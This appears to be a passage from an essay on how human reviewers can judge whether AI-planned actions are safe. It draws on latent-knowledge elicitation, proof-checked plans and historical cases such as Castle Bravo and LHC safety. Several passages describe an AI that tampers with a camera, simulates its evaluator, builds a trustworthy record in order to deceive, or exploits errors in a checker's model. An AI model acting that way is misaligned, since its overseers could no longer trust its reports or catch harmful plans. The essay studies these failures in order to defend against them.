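The physicists had several advantages that a safety reviewer may lack. The equations for light in an interferometer are well established, so they could trust a calculation that a design would work before they understood why, and they could take months to work out the reason. If they had built a design that failed, they would have lost only some money and effort. They also wanted to know only whether a design would produce one specified result, whereas a safety reviewer wants to know what else a plan will do. A simulator can show those other effects only if someone has included them in it.

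### The question nobody asks

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines a planner that answers every question truthfully. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as promised, its owner shares the plans online, and the world gets clean power. But the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The owner could have learned this by asking the model but never thought to ask, and nobody can take back the published plans.

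The owner knows what a bomb is and is missing only the link between the bomb and the generator. Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. He compares such a system to an ordinary table saw, which every user has to operate safely every time. If a saw is built to stop when it touches skin, its designers have to get the safety right only once.

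A reviewer who knows no physics can still ask every planner a broader question, such as whether publishing the plans is a good idea. That question would probably have been enough in Wentworth's story, but it requires more of the planner than truthfulness. A complete list of a generator's possible effects would be endless, so the planner has to judge which ones the reviewer would care about. A commenter on the scenario goes further and proposes that the AI keep talking to users until it is confident that they understand the consequences of what they have asked for.

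Inventors can also search for hazards systematically, using training, structured interviews and red teams (groups assigned to find ways to misuse or break a design). The chemical industry already does something similar in its hazard and operability studies, which help participants combine causes they know about but are bad at revealing ones they don't. In 2008, for example, the consultants in Louisville thought of the blocked valve but not the decomposing sugar.

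Another commenter doubts that mistakes are inevitable at all, since accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. If they keep falling fast enough, the total risk stays limited even over an unlimited time. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent this year and falls by a tenth every year after that. The chance that one ever happens is then at most

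$$0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.9} = 0.1.$$

If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a century would be about 63 per cent.

This argument is strong when applied to hazards that people meet often and survive, because they learn from each accident. It is weaker for the fusion generator, since people might first learn of the danger only after thousands of them had the plans. Planners may also become more capable while reviewers are still learning, which would counteract the decline.

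### Answers the reviewer cannot check

Asking the right question does not help much if the reviewer cannot tell whether the answer is true. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth gives the example of a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder and watches an enemy prepare some. To the lord, the work looks no more dangerous than a religious ceremony. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. However long they argue, he lacks the background to tell which of them is right. He could have his own people make the powder and see what happens, but he would be following instructions he does not understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

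A reviewer who does not know chemistry can hire a chemist, but may struggle to choose a good one. Wentworth points out that people who know little about software cannot easily tell a good software engineer from a bad one, and he thinks this is true of most fields.

The lord has more options than the story suggests. He could ask both advisers about matters he can check and give more weight to the one who is usually right. This works for honest errors, although an adviser with a good record on easy questions may do badly on hard ones, and a deceptive adviser could build a good record on purpose. He could also take precautions whenever either adviser warns him, without deciding who is right. How well that works depends on the number of false warnings. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and an adviser warns about 99 per cent of harmful plans and 5 per cent of safe ones. Then there will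 be about 50 false warnings for every true one, and a reviewer who stops every plan that draws a warning will be under heavy pressure to start ignoring them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Reviewers could avoid much of this difficulty if they could train a planner to report honestly what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of how to do this. Knowledge is "latent" when the AI system has it but its ordinary output does not reveal it.

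Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for the owner to follow. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks the same. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, so it ought to be able to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

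Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a component that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions. People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. The "direct translator" puts the information in the system's calculations into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, and those are the cases in which the owner needs the truth.

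Most of their report is a contest between proposed training methods and imagined cases in which each method fails:

- The owner could let a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people, so that the training data includes some deceptions with known answers. A simulator of a very careful human would still pass, because one person's trick is something another person could in principle work out. It would then miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.
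- AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics first. But training a neural network may be a cheaper way of acquiring knowledge than doing science that people can follow, so the planner could stay ahead of the best explanation its owners can afford.
- People could adopt whatever picture of the world predicts the data best. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then nobody would know how to use it to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

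They also considered ways to make training favour the direct translator, and found these insufficient too. They ruled out a method if they could conceive of a single case where it failed, so a method they rejected might still work on real systems. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

An impossibility theorem published in 2026 explains part of the difficulty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer about a variable $Y$ as the value the AI system believes most likely. Training rewards the value that the evaluator believes most likely. If both have a correct model of the world, the two answers are

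$$\text{honest: } \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid \text{what the AI observes}),$$

$$\text{rewarded: } \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid \text{what the evaluator observes}).$$

Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 training answers, all correctly. An honest system and one that simulates the evaluator can then both score 1,000, so feedback on behaviour cannot tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes in any situation outside the training set, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce the simulator. If the evaluator makes ten predictable mistakes during training, the honest system scores 990 and the simulator scores 1,000, so the most capable system by that measure is always dishonest.

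The theorem shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely, or rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. There is some evidence that those internal workings contain information these methods could use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and others in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that track the truth. The paper proposes training a model under labelled evaluators of varying quality, then asking the trained model to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. Since no ideal evaluator took part in the training, this too depends on how the model generalises.

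The vault example is partly encouraging for a reviewer with a missing variable. The owner needs to learn only that the diamond is gone, not how the camera was tampered with. Similarly, a reviewer can ask whether a plan will injure anyone without having a variable for the chemistry involved. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI system and its developers share one set of variables, and that each question names one of them. Under that assumption, a reviewer can ask about injuries but not about a quantity they have no name for.

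Honest reporting is also limited to what the planner knows. An honest Frigidaire engineer in 1930 would have reported that CFC-12 was safe. Thompson's evolutionary search had only scores, with no beliefs about electromagnetic coupling that anyone could have elicited.

### Imitative generalisation

Another way to convey a planner's knowledge is to search for an explanation that people can use themselves. Beth Barnes describes this approach in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a simplified account of Christiano's idea.

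Barnes's example is a set of labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and it will then fail on a husky standing on grass. Imitative generalisation instead looks for written instructions $z$ that people find plausible and that also lead them to the right labels. For a set $D$ of pictures $x$ with labels $y$, it chooses

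$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z) \Big].$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible a person finds the instructions $z$, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is how likely that person thinks the label $y$ is, given the picture $x$ and the instructions. The search needs too many of these judgements to ask people for each one, so in practice neural networks would learn to imitate them. "A husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any dog on snow" fit the training pictures equally well, so $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the same for both. People find the first far more plausible, so the search selects it. They can then use it to label new pictures, including huskies on grass.

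If this worked for a planner's knowledge of chemistry, reviewers would receive the missing science in a form they could apply to a plan. But Barnes calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and *Notes on Learning the Prior* also says that many details remained to be worked out. The main difficulty is how to write $z$. Text may be hopeless for expressing some knowledge, such as how proteins fold. Barnes suggests using a neural network with notes on what each part detects, so that people can rely on some parts without understanding them. For example, a blind person could label dogs by reading which detectors for ears and tails had responded. But nobody knows what kind of notes would let people use everything a large network has learned, or check that the notes are true. The objection about ontology mismatch also applies here.

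Relying on human judgement also makes the truth harder to recognise when it seems implausible. In 1930 an engineer might have thought it a thousand times more plausible that a seemingly harmless refrigerant was harmless than that it destroyed ozone high above the earth. If each observation is twice as likely under the strange explanation, ten of them are enough to overcome that preference, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. But the data has to contain such observations, and toxicity tests on guinea pigs produced none.

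### Teaching grandmasters

An experiment in chess shows that people can learn at least some of what a machine has discovered. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They looked for concepts in its neural network, representing each as a direction in the network's internal numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines from its search, and looked for a direction that consistently separated them.

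They then discarded most of the concepts they had found. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, and trained it on examples. Requiring such a version to serve as the student eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A test of whether the concept was absent from human games removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

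Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
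| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The players may simply have learned to look for odder moves. The study did not test this with a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games.

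One of the puzzles shows why such knowledge would matter to a reviewer. AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. The grandmaster made the natural move, taking the bishop straight to its final square. But the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose the game. Someone reviewing the moves one at a time would see no purpose in the bishop's detour.

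Unlike most reviewers, the grandmasters were among the best in the world in the relevant field and had a reliable standard to learn from in AlphaZero's choices. They still missed more than half of the final puzzles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The study also selected concepts for being teachable. A reviewer needs to learn whichever concept determines whether a plan is dangerous, and that filter could easily remove it.

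### How well AI systems recognise laboratory hazards

A reviewer could also leave the science to a second AI system that knows it. Some researchers rely on AI for such advice. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey at the University of Notre Dame in which over 10 per cent of graduate researchers regularly used language models to help design experiments.

LabSafety Bench tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and on 404 written scenarios. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 86.55 per cent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to list the hazards in a scenario without answer options, none scored above 70 per cent overall. They did best on the most common hazards (70 per cent on average) and worst on improper operation (53 per cent). They were better at predicting consequences, where the top score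 was 85.85 per cent. The tasks are not strictly comparable, but the pattern fits Wentworth's story, in which the model could have answered the question but nobody asked it.

Some of the hazard scores partly reflected how much a model wrote. GPT-4o-mini came first with 67.85 per cent, ahead of the larger GPT-4o, because it listed more hazards and so matched more of the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini. A reviewer who rewards long lists of warnings will get longer lists, and may have more trouble finding the important warning in them.

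Giving the models relevant documents often made their answers worse, and a specialised chemistry agent improved them only inconsistently. The models most often went wrong by concentrating on a dramatic danger and neglecting others. In one question about chemicals whose combined toxicity is greater than the sum of their separate effects, GPT-4o assumed that two substances with similar effects must reinforce each other, when their effects only add up.

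These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. The gap between multiple-choice and open questions has persisted, however. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 32 models on 164 laboratory tasks from the point of view of a machine doing the work, where a hazard may be as hard to see as transparent glassware. The models scored on average 32.0 per cent lower on less structured questions about laboratory safety than on general multiple-choice questions. High marks in a safety examination are therefore weak evidence that a system will notice a danger in a plan without having it pointed out.

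Newer systems will probably keep improving on such tests. But the tests compare a model's answers with lists of hazards that experts have approved, so even a perfect score would show only that the model can identify hazards those experts recognise. A model would get no credit for correctly identifying a danger the experts had missed.

### Do reviewers with the same training share the same gaps?

Extra reviewers, like extra safety arguments, help less if they all miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 per cent of hazards. Their mistakes may all be independent. Alternatively, one hazard in ten may be absent from everything they have learned from, so that they all miss it, while they miss the other hazards independently, at a rate that keeps each reviewer's total at 30 per cent.

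| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if mistakes are independent | Missed by all, if one hazard in ten is a shared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% |

With a shared gap, adding more reviewers of the same kind after the third achieves almost nothing.

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same published text, so they probably resemble the last column more than the middle one. Zhou and colleagues found consistent patterns of failure across the models they tested, which supports this. Human experts who studied from the same textbooks have the same problem to some degree, and so does a planner that reviews its own plan.

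An organisation can measure part of the overlap in what two reviewers miss by giving them the same set of hazards. If each misses 30 per cent and both miss the same 9 per cent, their mistakes look independent. If both miss the same 25 per cent, the second reviewer adds little. The test only covers hazards that someone knew well enough to include, so the true overlap may be larger.

Reviewers who share the same gaps in knowledge can still be useful, since over 90 per cent of the incidents in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study involved documented hazards. For undocumented hazards, it is more useful to add someone who learned from different sources, such as an operator who has run the equipment, a company with unpublished test results or a scientist from another field.

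### Mirror life

Biologists brought in experts from other fields in this way to assess mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Nobody has made a mirror cell, but for years some synthetic biologists saw making one as a worthwhile long-term goal. Their field had not seriously considered what might happen if such a cell escaped.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. They included people who had worked towards creating mirror cells, immunologists, ecologists, and specialists in plant disease and biosecurity. They argued that mirror bacteria might get past the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and could cause severe and irreversible harm. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support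 work with that aim. They did not call for an end to research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

The synthetic biologists knew how one might build the cell, but immunologists and ecologists had the expertise to judge whether other organisms could resist it. They applied what they knew to an organism that another field was planning, without having to discover a new law of nature. They did this when the cell's creation was probably still at least a decade away.

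Funders and governments cannot directly check the warning about mirror bacteria, because the decisive experiment would be to create them. But heeding it means giving up fairly little, since no industry depends on mirror bacteria and the related research on molecules can continue. A similar warning would be much harder to heed if it concerned a product already in wide use.

A reviewer cannot consult every field. One way to choose is to trace where a plan's products will go and what they will meet there, then ask people who study those places. For mirror bacteria, these are immunologists and ecologists. For CFC-12, they would have been atmospheric scientists, although in 1930 they could only have pointed out the gap in their knowledge.

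## Can limits that hold whatever the mechanism replace the missing science?

A reviewer who cannot get the science, or cannot tell whom to believe about it, can still ask what a plan could do at most. A mechanism-independent limit caps a plan's effects however the plan works. The simplest such limits come from conservation laws. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms without creating or destroying them, so a chemical plant cannot release more mercury than it has on site. A reviewer can work out that limit from delivery records without knowing how the plant works.

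Energy limits are harder to use, because a plan can draw on energy it did not bring. Suppose a robot carries a battery that holds one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. With an ordinary electric heater, that is enough to warm ten litres of water by about 86 degrees. With a heat pump, which takes extra heat from the air, the same battery can warm more water. With a match, the robot can burn down a barn. Conservation of energy guarantees only that

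$$E_{\text{released}} \le E_{\text{brought}} + E_{\text{surroundings}}.$$

The reviewer can read the first term off the battery. The second term depends on which stores of energy the plan can release, and identifying them usually takes some science.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released could heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, and nobody had done so by the first test in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified Los Alamos report in 1946.

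Their argument is an energy balance. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. The report calls the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor":

$$S(T) = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss at temperature } T}{\text{rate of energy production at temperature } T}.$$

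If $S$ is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

Konopinski, Teller and Marvin did not know the rate of energy production, so they used the highest rate they thought possible. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most favourable one. (A second calculation allowed for the electric repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart.) Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

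Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the report's warning that the safety factor $S$ falls to about 1.6 at the top of the range, a temperature equivalent to over 100 billion degrees. Since $S$ is inversely proportional to the reaction rate, a true rate 1.6 times the assumed one would have reduced $S$ to 1, leaving no margin. The report's second argument was that no bomb then under consideration could reach such a temperature. Real explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, where nitrogen nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse.

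In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction. Alexander Zucker, who did the experiments, was not told why anyone wanted the results. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Konopinski, Teller and Marvin had assumed. Wiescher describes the three physicists' estimate as crude but most likely a reliable upper limit.

The energy balance required no detailed account of how the burning would proceed, but it did assume that the reaction rate has a ceiling and that the radiation escapes. The second assumption is false in some places. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the inside of a star is not transparent, and that energy takes millions of years to leave the Sun. They also note that the fireball of the first test was briefly opaque and held its heat in. At that moment the low temperature was presumably the better protection.

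The 1946 report acknowledged a remote possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The energy limit also covered only one kind of harm, so a reviewer could have accepted the whole argument for it without learning about carbon-14. Neutrons from the bombs turned nitrogen in the air into this radioactive isotope, a reaction that, according to Wiescher and Langanke, the report did not address. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

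### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times the predicted yield. Some accounts give the prediction as 6 megatons. *Re* (Clark, 2001), a mailing-list post recalling a book by Bernard O'Keefe, who attended almost all the American tests, gives it as 5 "if everything went perfectly". Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

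The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers had assumed that one of them was inert, but it reacted too. Their model therefore included the isotope but had the wrong value for its contribution.

Even a maximum yield depends on a theory of which nuclei react, so it is not a limit that holds whatever the mechanism. The maximum is the amount of fuel multiplied by the energy each unit can release, and the theory determines what counts as fuel. The designers of Castle Bravo had the wrong theory, and in effect they assumed that a reaction whose rate they did not know had a rate of zero. Konopinski, Teller and Marvin also did not know a reaction's rate, but they assumed a deliberately high one.

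A limit that did not depend on any theory of the reactions would have to count all the energy equivalent to the bomb's mass, using $E = mc^2$. One kilogram is equivalent to about 21 megatons, so the limit for any ten-tonne object is over 200,000 megatons. That limit is certainly true, but a reviewer who relied on it could not approve a ten-tonne lorry. Useful limits are tighter because they include assumptions about what can happen. A reviewer should ask the planner to list those assumptions and explain why each quantity in the calculation cannot be larger.

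### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva accelerates protons and heavier nuclei to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Before it opened, some people feared it would create something that could destroy the earth. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) examined these fears for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, and concluded that the collisions posed no danger. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, but an independent panel had reached the same conclusion in 2003.

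A limit on the energy supplied would not have shown that the collisions were safe. Each proton collision releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, but the feared products would grow by consuming ordinary matter. Ellis and colleagues relied instead on natural precedent. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the earth with at least as much energy for billions of years.

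They estimate how often this has happened by multiplying the rate of sufficiently energetic cosmic rays per square centimetre by the earth's area and age:

$$(5 \times 10^{-14} \text{ per cm}^2 \text{ per second}) \times (5 \times 10^{18} \text{ cm}^2) \times (1.4 \times 10^{17} \text{ seconds}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{22}.$$

About $10^{17}$ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the detector's lifetime. Natural collisions on the earth have therefore already amounted to about 100,000 LHC programmes. The figure is about a billion for the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, and about $10^{31}$ for all the stars in the visible universe.

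The earth's survival is weaker evidence than the first of these figures suggests. If one LHC programme had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the earth, the chance of surviving 100,000 of them would be only about 1 in 22,000. But if the risk per programme were one in a million, the earth would have had a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all, and a one in a million risk of killing everyone alive is still large. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if the earth had been destroyed. The survival of other stars largely avoids both problems. Even if astronomers would have noticed only one stellar disaster in a billion, the record would still cover $10^{22}$ programmes.

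A more serious objection is that comparing the two kinds of collision by energy alone leaves out the speed of the particles they produce. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, the products fly onwards at high speed. The LHC collides two beams head-on, so heavy new particles would tend to be slow. A dangerous particle might therefore pass through the earth if a cosmic ray created it, but stay if the LHC did.

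Ellis and colleagues deal with this separately for each feared product. Microscopic black holes could form at the LHC only if space had extra dimensions, and physicists expect them to decay almost at once. If they were stable instead, electrically charged ones would stop inside the earth or the Sun even after starting fast, and billions would have accumulated there. Neutral ones might escape from the earth, but the dense matter of white dwarfs and neutron stars would stop them. If space-time has only five or six dimensions, such black holes would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them. If it has seven or more, a black hole would grow so slowly that the earth would be safe for billions of years.

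Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for an earlier American collider, relied partly on the Moon's survival as evidence of safety. The Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy nuclei in cosmic rays strike heavy nuclei in its surface directly. According to Ellis and colleagues, this argument needed two assumptions. One was that collisions between iron nuclei, which are common on the Moon, resemble those between the gold or lead nuclei used in colliders. The other was about how fast any strangelets would move, because lunar rock might break up fast ones before they could do damage. Later measurements at the American collider supported both assumptions.

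Another argument requires no assumption about speed. Heavy nuclei also collide in the space between stars, and any strangelets they created would end up in new stars and make them explode. Astronomers have not seen such explosions. But the argument works only if strangelets last long enough for stars to form.

The overall argument is persuasive because it rests on more than one comparison, so a flaw in the case from the Moon would not affect the one from new stars. Both still assume that nature has already produced whatever the LHC could produce, in places where it would have done visible damage. The formula for flawed arguments applies here too, so a reviewer should worry less about the exact size of $10^{31}$ than about whether the comparison leaves out a relevant difference, such as the one in speed, which it took particle physicists to notice.

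A reviewer cannot draw the same reassurance from precedent when something is new to nature. CFC-12 and mirror bacteria, for example, have no long natural record, and a reviewer can establish this without knowing how either could do harm.

### Small causes with large effects

Limits on a plan's own energy and materials are of little use against effects that draw on the surroundings. For example, a catalyst such as the chlorine from CFCs can act again and again, so the weight of a leak is a poor guide to the damage.

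Living things are even harder to limit by weight because they reproduce. A cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would become more than a tonne of cells after 60 doublings, which would take two and a half days at one doubling an hour. Growth stops when the food runs out, so conservation of mass still sets a limit, but that limit depends on how much food the cells can reach and hardly at all on how many cells someone released.

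Sending information takes almost no energy or material, but it can have large effects. For example, someone who receives the design of a machine can build it with their own energy and materials.

A reviewer can sometimes set a limit on the route by which harm arrives. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, gives an example from the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Someone who knows nothing about music can be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, because loud sound damages hearing whatever instrument produces it. The limit does not protect against harm by other routes, such as a calm announcement at 60 decibels that sends a crowd towards the wrong exit.

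Isolation makes energy and mass limits useful again by limiting the energy and material available to an effect. A reaction in a strong sealed vessel or a microbe in a sealed flask can use only what is inside. The reviewer still needs to know that the container will hold. Information is harder to isolate, because a plan is usually pointless if nobody sees its results.

### Keeping plans where the coarse model works

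A reviewer can approve only those plans for which the coarse model is adequate, instead of bounding every possible plan. Digital electronics works this way. The voltage in a wire varies continuously, but engineers describe it as 0 or 1, and they follow design rules that make this description true.

One set of rules concerns voltage. In a long-established family of 5-volt chips, a gate that outputs a 0 must produce no more than 0.4 volts, and the next gate must treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A gate that outputs a 1 must produce at least 2.4 volts, and the next gate must treat anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. Interference of up to 0.4 volts therefore doesn't change whether the next gate reads a 0 or a 1. The next gate also produces a clean output of its own, so small errors don't build up from one gate to the next.

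Another rule concerns timing. While a gate is switching, its voltage passes through the range between 0 and 1, and the digital description is temporarily false. A clock tells the circuit's memory elements when to read their inputs, and each tick must wait until the voltages have settled:

$$T_{\text{clock}} \ge t_{\text{memory}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{memory}}$ is the time a memory element takes to output its stored value, $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the delay through the slowest chain of gates, and $t_{\text{setup}}$ is how long the next memory element needs its input to be steady before reading it. If these are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 billionths of a second, a clock that ticks once every billionth of a second is slow enough.

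Engineers also limit the temperature, the supply voltage and the number of gates that one output may drive. Within these limits, every voltage that counts as 0 leads to the same next digital state. This meets the requirement on steps for an adequate coarse model. A reviewer can then check a design using logic alone, because the limits exclude the conditions in which the rest of the chip's physics would affect the answer.

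Even these rules can miss flaws such as Rowhammer, which became public in 2014 and lets a program change data in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Each access is legitimate, but together they disturb the electric charge in cells that the digital model treats as separate. Ordinary programs rarely access memory this way, so the chips had seemed reliable.

A chemical plant can follow the same strategy by using approved components and keeping to temperatures and pressures already tested. The reviewer then needs to check only whether the plan stays within those ranges. However, the process has to stay within them even when equipment fails, which the processes at T2 and in Louisville did not. The rules also have to cover combinations of components. The digital rules do this by requiring each gate to accept the worst output permitted from the gate before it.

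These limits still require science, because someone has to know enough to choose the ranges and to recognise which combinations matter. But they can do that work once, and reviewers without that knowledge can then apply the rules to thousands of plans.

The price is the loss of any benefit that lies outside the rules. Ordinary digital rules would have prohibited Thompson's compact circuit, for example. Sometimes the price is small, as it was when the fusion controller lost the use of certain coils. To see when the price is worth paying, let $p$ be the share of plans outside the rules that would do harm, $H$ the average harm from each of those and $B$ the average benefit from each of the others. Rejecting all plans outside the rules is better than accepting them all only if

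$$pH > (1 - p)B.$$

If one plan in a thousand would do harm, the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit only when the harm is more than 999 times as large as the benefit of a harmless plan. That is plausible for a new organism that could spread around the world, but less so for a new circuit on a laboratory bench.

### What a proof of safety proves

A mathematical proof may seem to offer a stronger guarantee than any of these rules. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad proposed building an AI system around such proofs. People and AI systems would write a formal model of the world and a list of outcomes to avoid. An AI planner would search for a plan, and a checker would verify a proof that the plan avoids them. The checker could be simple and trustworthy even if the planner were complex and untrustworthy.

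Since nobody knows the exact truth about the world, the proof would cover a whole set of models, without requiring a probability for each. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set and $\pi$ the plan, the theorem has roughly the form

$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } M \text{ in } \mathcal{M}.$$

The theorem is only about the models in $\mathcal{M}$. It applies to the real world only if one of those models describes the relevant part of the world closely enough. That is a scientific claim, so the checker cannot prove it.

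In the earlier example, step B does harm once three As have left their residue. If B is harmless in every model in the set, the checker will correctly accept a proof that AAAB is safe, and the plan will then do harm. If B can do harm after three As in even one model, no such proof exists and the reviewer can reject the plan. A larger set of models therefore gives more protection, but only against possibilities that someone has thought to include. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem of facts nobody has considered.

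davidad argues that the model need not contain all of science. As Kolly and Segerie explain, it could omit advanced physics, because the checker would reject any plan that might interfere with experiments at a place like CERN. It would need to include chemistry for a robot doing a chemistry experiment, but usually not for other activities in the same room. This restricts plans to conditions in which the model is adequate, just as the digital rules do. The weak point is deciding when chemistry matters. To the supervisor at Whitehall Leather, the fatal delivery looked like a routine unloading, and someone building a world model might classify it the same way.

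davidad also expected that if one of the plan's main assumptions was false, people would find out before using the system. This seems more likely for some assumptions than for others. If finding the proofs is too hard, that will be obvious. If the world model lacks a variable, the proofs may go through more easily than they should. A commenter on the proposal adds that any system capable of finding a suitable plan would put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem, since its search would favour plans that exploit errors in the model.

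davidad has since marked the proposal as largely outdated, and parts of it developed into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended certificates as arguments that a controller "composed with a world model satisfies its specification", which keeps the dependence on the model explicit. The programme originally set out to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised AI of its own.

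By May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is funding eight projects in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Software is a favourable place to start because engineers have already built computers to behave as the digital model describes, whereas nobody designed hot sugar syrup to follow a simple model. Ammann, who now directs the programme, cites the example of seL4 in its updated plan, *Safeguarded AI*. Researchers had proved this operating-system core correct, and it withstood sustained attacks in tests that included a helicopter. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to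 examine those most carefully. The programme also aims to develop monitors that compare a running system's observations with its world model and report any mismatch. Such a monitor could reveal a variable missing from the model, provided the variable affects something the system measures.

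## Can testing replace understanding?

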